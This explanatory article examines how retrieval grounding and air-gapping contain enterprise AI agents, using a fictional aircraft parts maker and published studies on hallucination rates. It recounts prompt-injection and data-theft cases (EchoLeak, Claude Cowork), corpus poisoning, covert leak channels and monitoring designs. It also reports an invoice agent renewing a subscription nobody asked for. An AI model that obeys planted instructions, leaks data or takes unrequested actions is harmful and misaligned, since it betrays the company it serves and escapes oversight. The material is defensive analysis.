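# Containing enterprise AI agents with retrieval grounding and air-gapped deployment: what these measures protect against and where they fall short

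## What are retrieval grounding and air-gapping, and what are they meant to stop?

Retrieval grounding and air-gapping are two safeguards for artificial intelligence systems that work with an organisation's internal records. A system with retrieval grounding looks up documents that the organisation holds and bases its answers on them, usually with citations. This is meant to stop it from giving answers that the records don't support. Air-gapping is meant to stop the records from leaving the organisation. The machines that run the system have no connection to outside networks, so data can leave only when a person carries it out.

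Such a system is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), attributes these models' ability to work through a task on their own to in-context learning, which lets a model take on a new task from the text it is given, with no further training. The survey also identifies the weakness that retrieval addresses. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, and on new or obscure questions, such as those about a company's private contracts, it tends to hallucinate, meaning that it makes statements that are false or that the documents supplied to it do not support.

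An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and provides with tools for tasks such as searching files or changing records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, calls that software the harness and compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the order and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent interprets the invoice, picks its own tools and adapts when information is missing, which makes it more useful than conventional software and much harder to predict.

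The example from here on is a made-up aircraft parts manufacturer whose purchasing department uses an agent. The agent reads supply contracts and supplier emails, answers staff questions such as what it would cost to cancel a titanium order, and drafts purchase orders, which a buyer approves before they go out. The files it can search include negotiated prices, customers' drawings and notes on how much the company will concede in its next negotiation. A competitor would pay for those files, and one wrong order could delay an assembly line.

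### From document to cited answer

Grounding uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and gives them to the model to answer from. Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question.

The company first chooses what goes into the corpus, such as signed contracts, price lists and the purchasing mailbox, and sets up software to copy it in. A program then splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a forty-page contract covers too many subjects to make a useful search result. However, a clause can end up in one passage and its exception in the next.

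A second, smaller model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists, so the list for "penalty for late delivery" is close to the list for "liquidated damages in the event of delay", although the phrases share no words. A vector database stores each list with a pointer to its source, forming the index.

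When a buyer types a question, the same embedding model converts it into a list of numbers, and a component called the retriever compares that list with the stored ones. A common yardstick treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The similarity score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the pipeline into eight steps and writes this one as a function R, which takes the question q and the corpus D and returns a small set of documents, D_q. Many systems then use another model to read the shortlisted passages alongside the question and rank them again. The similarity score measures only closeness of meaning, so a lapsed contract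 or a forgery scores as high as the valid contract if the wording is the same.

Software then combines the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, q′ = (q, D_q), and the model, G, produces the answer y = G(q′). Arzanipour and colleagues point out that the answer draws on both the retrieved passages and what the model learned in training. Nothing in the formula ensures that the answer follows the passages when the two disagree. Developers usually add an instruction to answer only from the passages, which strongly influences the answer but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

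In the last step, the model or the software around it attaches a citation to each statement. This is an advantage over an answer with no sources, because a reader can open the source and compare it with the statement. But the basic pipeline doesn't include that comparison, so somebody has to make it.

### When the model runs the search

In this basic form, the system searches once, before the model starts working on the question, so the results depend on how the user first worded it. If the search returns the wrong passages, the model cannot search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), a Google Research article, gives a simple example in which someone asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X. The project's documents mention only the server's ID, and the specifications are stored under that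 ID in another database. A single search finds the project's documents but never reaches the database.

Agentic RAG hands the search to the model, which decides what to look for, which files to open and when it has enough. Mishra and colleagues define it formally as a sequence of decisions under partial information. At each step t the system holds a working memory M_t, which begins with the user's question. The model chooses one of four kinds of action: retrieve something, reason about what it has, use another tool, or stop. Whatever comes back, call it o_t, joins the memory:

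M_(t+1) = M_t ∪ {o_t}

The loop continues until the model ends it or reaches a fixed limit on steps, and the model then answers from what is in the memory. The model has only "partial information" because it sees the results of its own searches, not the whole corpus. It therefore judges whether the evidence is sufficient without access to anything those searches missed.

Google's version splits the work among several agents. One plans which databases to consult, another rewrites the request as a set of short queries, and a third runs the searches. Another then compares the findings and a rough draft with the original request and lists what is missing. In the article's example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medicines and the diet. The checking agent finds that allergies are missing and sends the query writer back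 to look for words such as "rashes". The second search then finds the entry in files that the first had missed. Rashtchian and Juan report that the system, which had to pick the right collection out of four, correctly answered 90.1 per cent of a set of multi-step test questions.

The loop helps the parts maker because a question about the warranty on one batch of bearings may need the order, then the supplier's part number, then a master agreement signed years earlier. But a bad passage, which would spoil only one answer in the fixed pipeline, enters the agent's memory in the loop. There it can influence the next search, the choice of the next file and, if the agent has tools that change records, the next action. Mishra and colleagues list errors that compound from step to step, corrupted memory, and faults that cascade through tools among the main risks of the design.

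### Degrees of isolation

Isolation comes in degrees, and the loosest form in common use is the private cloud, in which a provider reserves computing capacity for one customer and separates it from other customers' capacity. The provider still runs the machines, and the system can normally reach the internet unless the customer blocks it.

A private network with permitted paths goes further. The company draws a boundary around the machines, data and people it treats as inside, and blocks all traffic across it except to a short list of destinations, such as a mail gateway, an update server and the service that hosts the model. Each destination is a possible egress path, meaning a way for data to leave. In disconnected operation, the system runs for weeks or months with no outside connection, but it is designed to be reconnected from time to time, for instance to install updates. Several vendors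 now sell language models that can run this way.

The strictest form is the air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so that "data is transferred through the interface only manually, under human control". Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has the same wording.

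That wording does not mention wireless connections. In 2022, members of an industry mailing list on network security discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that readers would then think it was enough to switch off wireless in software. He wanted a separation that nobody could overcome without leaving physical evidence, such as an unexpected cable. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a trade-press definition, describes a machine that cannot connect to others by wire or wirelessly.

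NIST's glossary also has a second, less familiar use of "air gap". Its *logical perimeter* entry places everyone who receives a system's output without reliable human review inside that system's perimeter, and notes that the place where such review happens is commonly called an "air gap". This definition suits agents fairly well. If the parts maker let its agent send purchase orders that nobody had read, its suppliers would be inside the perimeter, even if the company had physically disconnected its network.

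Where the model runs matters as much as the network. A company can keep the harness, the files and the index on its own servers and still rent the model from a provider. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved passages and the results of tool use may then all go to the provider, which processes them on its own machines. To avoid this, the company has to run the model inside the boundary. That generally means using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or a copy that a provider agrees to install on site.

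### The confinement problem

The worry that a program might leak the data it works on is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing any program from leaking data in this way the "confinement problem".

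Retrieval grounding adds citations, which make bad work easier to spot, while air-gapping is meant to prevent leaks, because nobody can count on spotting them.

Lampson sorted the routes a leak might take into three classes. Storage channels are files and similar places where the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce anyway, such as a bill, whose exact amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, one program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another can read the signal from the resulting slowdowns.

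Total isolation, in which a confined program may call no other program, would block every leak. Lampson rejected it as "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. Under more workable rules, the program keeps no memory between calls, and anything it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from published prices and the service can only accept or refuse it, an arrangement Lampson compared to purchase orders in industrial procurement. Where full control is too burdensome, the customer can instead limit how much information a covert channel could carry.

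These rules are hard to apply to a purchasing agent, which calls many tools, some written by other companies, and may well keep notes from one session to the next. The orders it drafts are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, since quantities, dates and free-text remarks all go to an outside firm and any of them could carry something the company did not mean to send. Lampson's remedy still works for part of this, because ordinary software can fill in the price from the contract and the quantity from the stock system, which leaves the agent fewer fields to write in. A cap on the size of the leak protects less than it did in 1973, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, because a capable agent can use a single bit to reveal the one fact that does the most damage.

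Recent designs apply the same thinking to agents, with explicit assumptions. *Kairos* (2026), a system for policing agents' actions, places the model, its tools, its memory and any programs it starts inside one boundary, and sends every outside effect through a few monitored channels. The monitor therefore treats an effect the same way whether a tool or a script caused it. The guarantee holds only if there are no other channels and the host machine and monitor work correctly. If an outside provider hosts the model, that provider must also not collude with an attacker. Running the model inside the boundary makes this last assumption unnecessary.

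### Who or what could do the harm

Security engineers start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Shirey separates outside attacks, by people with no authority to use the system, from inside attacks, by people who are authorized to use it but do so in ways that whoever authorized them did not approve. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers on a RAG system by whether they can inspect the inner workings of the model and the retriever, and whether they already know some of the documents or training data. Their strongest attacker, the "aware insider", meets both criteria. Their weakest can only ask questions and read the answers, but even that may be enough to work out whether a particular document is in the corpus. For an agent that reads the company's mail, it also matters who can add a document. At the parts maker, anyone who knows the purchasing department's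 email address can add one.

Six threats cover most of what could go wrong there.

| Threat | At the parts maker | Is grounding meant to stop it? | Is isolation meant to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | An intruder tries to reach the price files over the internet | No | Yes; this is its main purpose |
| Cloud or model provider | The provider's staff or systems can read prompts that contain contract terms | No | Yes, provided the model also runs inside |
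| Careless or hostile employee | A buyer asks for files outside the job, or photographs an answer | No | In part; it closes network routes but leaves the person inside |
| Author of a retrieved document | An outside firm's email contains text aimed at the agent | No; retrieval delivers the text | In part; it keeps data from leaving but does not protect the answer |
| Compromised technology supplier | An update, or the model itself, arrives with hidden behaviour | No | In part; it hinders remote control but does not inspect what people bring in |
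| Agent that errs or pursues the wrong aim | The agent invents a price, or takes on a commitment nobody wanted | In part; it reduces errors of fact | In part; it limits how far the effects can spread |

Grounding offers little protection against the threats in this table because it was designed to make a model less likely to invent an answer when it lacks knowledge. That design assumes that the documents are trustworthy and that the reader is entitled to see them. Companies that list grounding among their security measures are using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

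The last row contains two different failures. An invented price is an error of fact, and a citation gives the buyer a fair chance of catching it. But an agent can pursue the wrong aim even when all its facts are correct. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor is on the approved list and the sum is within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. Accurate documents would not prevent this, nor would an air gap if the agent and the payment system were on the same side of it. OpenAI uses the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent can still do after all enforced controls are counted. An agent with authority to place orders can have a large blast radius even if it is well grounded and well isolated.

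### Three conditions for data theft

The least familiar figure in the table is the person who writes a retrieved document. That person can use prompt injection, a term coined by the software developer Simon Willison, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why this works. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved email all reach the model as one continuous sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

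Willison argues that injection can lead to data theft only when three conditions hold at once: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. The ways data can get out are easy to overlook. They include a request to a website, an image loaded from an outside address, and a link shown to the user to click.

All three conditions were present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's mail and files. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in early 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. As Willison (2025) recounts, the attack began with one email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, grounding worked as designed and retrieved text that matched the question, which could include that email alongside genuine documents.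 The email's text then led Copilot to put private data in a web address that pointed outside the company. Several of Microsoft's safeguards failed to stop this. A filter for injected instructions missed the ones in the email, a check on outgoing links did not cover every way of writing a link, and the list of approved destinations was too broad.

Models have become harder to fool since then. In a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models in its coding agent's automatic mode. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomes the result but asks for more independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could stop an agent from running an outside software package that steals data. The test covered 72 scenarios in a coding tool, which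 is a different setting from a purchasing department's inbox.

Willison advises removing one of the conditions instead of relying on the model's judgement, but grounding limits which one can be removed. It supplies the private data by design, and often the untrusted content too, because a useful corpus includes text that outsiders wrote. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to read suppliers' emails. Isolation targets the remaining condition, a way to send data out, which Willison (2026) considers by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful.

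Network isolation has to be thorough to work. In January 2026, researchers got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only approved addresses. They succeeded because those addresses included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account. A full air gap allows no such connections, but purchase orders must still cross it to reach the supplier, even if a clerk carries them on a disk.

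Blocking the agent from sending data out also leaves the other two conditions in place. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this purpose, but OpenAI says an injection hidden in an uploaded file can still affect the model's behavior and the accuracy of its answer. At the parts maker, an email that can no longer cause the agent to send the price list to a competitor might still cause it to recommend the competitor's bearings.

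## Does grounding in internal documents make an agent's answers reliable?

A grounded answer can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the documents. Suppose the parts maker signed a titanium contract in 2023 with a cancellation fee of 10 per cent, and an amendment in 2025 raised the fee to 15 per cent. Both files are genuine and in the corpus. A buyer asks about the fee, the retriever returns the 2023 contract, and the agent answers "10 per cent" with a link to the clause. The answer matches the clause, but if the company cancelled, it would owe one and a half times what the buyer expects.

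Reliability here involves three properties, and an answer can have any of them without the others. An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support everything in it. It is correct if it is true, which here means that it matches the contract now in force. It is properly cited if each source supports the statement it is attached to. The titanium answer is faithful and properly cited, but incorrect. If the agent had answered "15 per cent" with a link to a freight invoice, the answer would have been correct but badly cited.

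People use the word "hallucination" for failures of any of these properties, so a published rate means little without its definition. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of three legal research tools whose makers had promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination. They count a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply. The 10 per cent answer is a hallucination by that definition, but not by the usual one in computer science, under which an answer only has to follow the passages supplied.

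The results are dated, because they describe the tools as they were in spring 2024. The researchers put 202 legal questions to each tool and marked the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions, which was less often than GPT-4 did without any documents but fell well short of what the advertising promised. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, gave a correct and properly cited answer 65 per cent of the time.

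### When the search misses the passage

A model can be faithful only to the passages it receives, and retrieval often misses the right one. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested their own retrieval agent on FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages each. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the page that held the answer, it got 94 per cent of the questions right. They report 24 per cent for conventional RAG but do not name the model used, so a weaker model may account for part of the gap.

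One agent can search the whole corpus, look for a phrase within a document, open a document at a chosen line, and summarise its findings when its memory fills up. Using GPT-5-mini, it answered 92 per cent of the FinanceBench questions correctly, almost as many as when the model was given the right page.

BRIGHT, a set of 861 questions from online forums, allows a cleaner comparison. The score depends on ranking the right web page first. Microsoft's search engine, used once per question, scored 8.4 per cent. With the same engine, the agent scored 43.5 per cent using GPT-5-mini and 49.6 per cent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the model search again and read further.

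To achieve this gain, the agent processed 2.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per question as a single search did on BRIGHT, and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. In trials before release, the team sent simple questions to the conventional pipeline and used the agent only for hard ones.

The agent also did badly on questions that need many documents. On one part of BRIGHT, where each question had about seven relevant pages, its best score was 7.1 per cent, against 5.4 per cent for plain keyword search. Suresh and colleagues explain that they built it to find a few valuable documents rather than to cover many. FinanceBench could not reveal this weakness because each of its questions concerns a single filing. A purchasing department asks both kinds of question. "What is the fee in the titanium contract?" needs one clause, but "Which of our suppliers may raise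 prices mid-contract?" needs every contract, and if the answer omits two suppliers, a reader cannot tell from the list that they are missing.

### Passages that are relevant but not enough

A search can return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes relevant passages from sufficient ones. It defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. In one example, the question is what country Ali lives in. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If another sentence mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

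Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so software can run it while the system is working. The researchers had a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sort 115 difficult examples, and it agreed with human labels 93 per cent of the time. But because the test doesn't use the true answer, it can't show whether the answer in the passages is correct. The 2023 titanium contract counts as sufficient context for "10 per cent" because it settles the question, even if it settles it incorrectly.

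The researchers then looked at what models do when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. Ideally a model would abstain, or decline to answer, but retrieval made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 per cent without retrieval to 52 per cent with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent. Many of the extra answers were right, but when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The researchers suspect that the mere presence of related text made the models more confident.

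A company has more reason to insist on sufficient context than the public benchmarks suggest. The models answered between 35 and 62 per cent of questions correctly with insufficient context, through lucky guesses, sensible inference or facts learned in training, which seems to count against a strict rule of abstaining whenever the evidence is thin. But those questions were about public matters, and no model learned the parts maker's cancellation fees in training. A buyer who needs evidence for a figure also has little use for a correct guess.

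These models all date from 2024, and the size of the effect may be quite different in the newest ones. Current products use the same idea. In Google's system, the agent that looks for gaps applies this test between searches. Rashtchian and Juan, who described that system and also co-wrote the 2024 study, report accuracy up to 34 per cent higher than with standard RAG. Their 90.1 per cent score came from 824 questions over 2,676 documents, and a language model marked the answers.

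Like Microsoft's figures, these come from the developer. The questions concern public facts, such as the running time of the last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H*, so the model may have relied partly on memory for some answers. The article also does not separate the remaining tenth into wrong answers and refusals, a distinction that would matter to a company.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

The titanium contract is an example of a passage that is true but about the wrong time. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how such passages affect a model. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions in which the passage was about the wrong time, place or entity, and each question included the option "insufficient information". One type of question asks for the minimum wage in a US state on a given date, and the passage gives the true figure for a different year. For comparison, they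 wrote a false passage for each question, which attached the same wrong answer to the right date or place.

The tests covered six open-weight models and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage. When shown alone, a true passage about the wrong thing led the models to switch to the wrong answer 29.3 per cent of the time, and a false passage did so 75.4 per cent of the time. When the models also saw the right passage, these rates fell to 0.9 per cent and 21.0 per cent. The false passage misled the models 38.1 per cent of the time when it came before the right one, but only 3.9 per cent when it came after.

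So if the retriever had found both titanium documents, with their dates, the agent would probably have got the fee right. But dates can get lost when software splits a file into passages. A contract usually carries its date on the first page, so the passage about cancellation may read only "the fee is 10 per cent". Without a date, this appears to describe the current fee, which is wrong. Whether it misleads the model may then depend on which passage comes first in the prompt, and the retriever typically ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question.

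The models were also poor at detecting the mismatch when asked about it directly. On a sample of 200 questions, they identified only 62.4 per cent of the true but misplaced passages as not applying, although each passage explicitly stated its date, place or subject. Even when they identified the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3 per cent of the time if given only that passage. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it. Larger models may well do better. But each model was tested only on questions it could already answer, and it would have no such knowledge of a private contract to check an outdated version against.

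Attaching dates to passages and removing lapsed contracts from the index would deal with much of this, but outdated facts can also appear in current documents. Magesh and colleagues found Lexis+ AI stating an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but the tool took its answer from that case's description of an earlier ruling, which the Supreme Court had since overturned. Similarly, a supplier's email to the parts maker last week might mention a price from two years ago, and a filter that checks the age of documents would let it through.

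### Combining facts and inventing them

A model can combine facts incorrectly even when it has every relevant document. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tests for this by giving the model a whole set of documents at once, so errors cannot come from retrieval. The test, called RIKER, starts with a database about an imaginary business and generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. The database supplies the correct answer to every question, so no person or model has to judge the replies.

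Reading one document was much easier for the models than combining several. Roig tested 24 models on a set of 369 documents totalling about 128,000 tokens. The best model overall, Qwen3-Next-80B, correctly answered 94.0 per cent of questions about single documents, but only 80.8 per cent of those that required it to count, add up or compare facts from several. GLM-4.5 scored slightly higher on single documents, at 94.8 per cent, but only 68.5 per cent on the combined questions. A purchasing agent faces the same kind of task when somebody asks for the total value of all open orders with one supplier. It would be safer for the agent to have the order database calculate the total.

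About a tenth of the questions were deliberately unanswerable from the documents, so any specific answer was invented. Some were about people or companies that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about clauses that a particular lease did not contain, such as a pet deposit in a lease with no rule on pets. Mistral-Large-3 answered 89.4 per cent of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 40.0 per cent of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 invented answers to 7.9 per cent of them. A model's accuracy on answerable questions is evidently a poor guide to how often it will invent an answer when the documents contain none.

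Giving the model more text does not make up for a weak search either. Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent with 32,000 tokens of documents to 68.3 per cent with 200,000, and GLM-4.6's fell from 90.5 to 34.3 per cent. Roig tested open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores will date quickly. His method should last longer, because anyone can generate new documents that no model has seen.

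### How often complete systems go wrong

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) evaluated retrieval and answering together. They paired four models with two retrievers, BM25, which matches words, and E5, which uses embeddings. Of the 317 expert-checked questions, 149 were in English on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 were in French on a national civil code.

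They broke each answer into claims, the smallest statements that could be checked separately, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that were hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Retriever and model | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers |
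|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

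The two rates can differ widely for the same system. With BM25, GPT-5 got only 1.5 per cent of its GDPR claims wrong, but it wrote about 18 claims per answer, and one answer in five contained a wrong claim. Most of the faulty answers in the study had just one unsupported claim, which a reader has to find among many sound ones.

No retriever in the table is clearly best. Switching from BM25 to E5 raised GPT-5's answer-level rate on both bodies of law but cut Mixtral's rate on the civil code from 41.1 to 13.7 per cent. Using a better model did not always help either, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 when both used E5.

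Das and colleagues then repeated the test with 142 new questions from a legal expert and concluded that the earlier pattern held. It broadly did for the weakest model, but not at the top of the ranking. BM25 with GPT-5 had been the best system on the civil code, with faults in 8.3 per cent of answers. On the expert's civil-code questions it had faults in 33.8 per cent, no better than E5 with the small Llama model. E5 with GPT-4 hardly changed, from 9.5 to 8.5 per cent. A company choosing a system from someone else's benchmark could easily pick the wrong one, and would learn more from testing with a hundred questions from its own buyers.

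The systems had particular trouble with questions that contained a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. Depending on the system, between 11.5 and 53.9 per cent of answers to the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this kind were faulty. A buyer could ask such a question by accident, for example by asking how much notice "the cancellation clause" requires when the contract has no such clause.

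The study has two weaknesses. The newest model in it is GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. It also reports a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, and in several rows this is higher than the broader rate that includes them, for example 16.6 per cent of answers against 8.3. That should be impossible, so it is safer not to use the stricter figures until someone explains the discrepancy.

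### Checking citations and declining to answer

Citations can mislead readers who rely on them to catch these faults. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it answered that a Missouri law makes it an offence to camp on state land without permission, and linked to the case in which the court had struck that law down. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and the link did lead to a real document. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the reader must open the source, understand it and compare it with the answer to notice them.

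Software can do part of that comparison. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a system from the company FlowX.AI that checks extracted figures against the source text. An extracted total earns 0.30 points if the exact figure appears in the document, another 0.40 if it appears next to a label such as "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. In their worked example, the correct €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the score falls to 0.30 and the system sends the document to a person. This is a sensible check for purchase orders, but it would also give a full score to a price from a lapsed contract, because that price is in the document.

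The paper concedes that every model can hallucinate, but argues that six layers of checks and monitoring can still keep a hallucination from reaching the user unnoticed. Its own evaluation does not support this. The evaluation tested a simple version of the matching check on 2,700 answers from older models, in which people had marked unsupported statements. Initially, 65.1 per cent of the answers had no such statements. After the system withheld the half with the weakest support, the share rose to 76.0 per cent. About 324 of the 1,350 answers that would still have reached a user contained a hallucination.

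Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that they tested two of the six layers and that the figures in their insurer case study are hypothetical. The two layers were the matching check and a language model that judges whether the source supports the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored about 0.85 at telling faulty answers from clean ones, and the matching check scored 0.64. Averaging the two scores gave no improvement over the judge alone. The matching check was most useful on text written from structured records, where it caught 95 per cent of the faulty answers, though about a third of its alarms were false. On free-text questions, roughly four alarms in five were false.

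A simpler remedy is to tell the model to decline when the documents do not answer the question. When Wang and colleagues tried this, it roughly halved the errors caused by true but misplaced passages, mainly because the models declined far more often. It also reduced accuracy even when the right passage was present. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that such prompting fails in small models. Its test replaces the answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one, so the only correct response is to decline.

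Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate program that uses the test for sufficient context and the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide whether to release an answer. It raised the share of correct answers among those released by 2 to 10 per cent. A company can set a higher threshold for releasing answers about contract terms than answers to routine questions.

Whatever the method, refusals should be reported alongside errors. In the 2024 legal tests, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions, because it declined to answer, missed the point or cited nothing. Buyers whose agent gave incomplete answers that often would probably go back to asking a colleague.

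### Errors over many steps

An agent that has to find a contract, check it for amendments, look up stock and work out a delivery date can make a mistake at any step. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, an agent would complete a 20-step task without error about 67 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require about 99.7 per cent accuracy per step. Shorter tasks are much less affected. Microsoft's agent used fewer than five tool calls per question on BRIGHT, and at 98 per cent per step, five steps all succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

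The formula can overestimate how often tasks fail. It treats every error as final, but when a search finds nothing, the agent can usually try other words and lose only time. Errors also tend to cluster. If one outdated contract spoils ten steps of the same task, only that task fails, and more of the other tasks succeed than the formula predicts.

It can also be too optimistic if the agent becomes less accurate as its memory fills with text, as Roig's models did with longer sets of documents, and it leaves out the compounding errors that Mishra and colleagues warn of. For instance, the agent may search for a part number it invented, retrieve genuine documents about the wrong part, and give an answer that is faithful to those documents but wrong.

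Checks between steps can stop an error from carrying into the next step. Suppose a check catches four errors in five and the agent then corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 67 to about 92 per cent. This works only if the check uses evidence that the agent missed. A second model that reads the same 2023 contract will confirm the 10 per cent fee. A lookup in the company's register of contract amendments would catch the error, because the register is a separate source of evidence. Răduță and colleagues similarly point out that when the retriever has fetched a convincing but wrong passage, the model that wrote the answer and the model that judges it may agree on the same falsehood.

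### Sound answers and unwanted actions

All these measures apply to an agent's statements rather than its actions. Software can check whether a passage supports the statement "the cancellation fee is 15 per cent". If the agent sends the supplier a cancellation notice, software can't check that action in the same way, because no clause in the contract can show that the company wanted to send it.

Grounding limits only what an agent says, so its actions can be limited only through the permissions on its tools. An agent asked only for the fee to cancel the titanium order could give the right fee, cite the right clause and then cancel the order. OpenAI's invoice agent similarly tried to renew a subscription without being asked.

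## What happens when a retrieved document is planted or contains instructions?

The wrong answers described so far came from genuine documents. A corpus can also hold documents written to mislead the agent, and planting one in an internal corpus is easier than it may sound. The parts maker has verified very little of the text it stores. Its purchasing mailbox holds whatever suppliers, would-be suppliers and strangers send to it. Its shared drive holds quotations and data sheets that other firms wrote, its support tickets quote customers at length, and any employee can edit its wiki.

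*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that designers of RAG systems tend to prepare for users who ask hostile questions, but that agents must also handle hostile documents, which they can retrieve when an honest employee asks an ordinary question.

### False evidence and hostile instructions

A planted document can mislead an agent with false evidence or with an instruction. Using false evidence is called corpus poisoning, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) treats separately from prompt injection. A bearings firm could poison the parts maker's corpus by sending a data sheet that overstates the load its product can carry. The agent would then quote the figure and cite the sheet. In a prompt injection, the firm might instead send an email that asks any AI reading it to rank the firm first.

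A defence against injection may not protect against poisoning. A model can learn to ignore commands in documents, but a false load rating contains no command, and the company installed the agent to use figures from documents. Developers therefore need to test for both. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which presents a defence for systems that search the web, tests it separately against each attack by replacing the text of a retrieved document with either a false account or an instruction.

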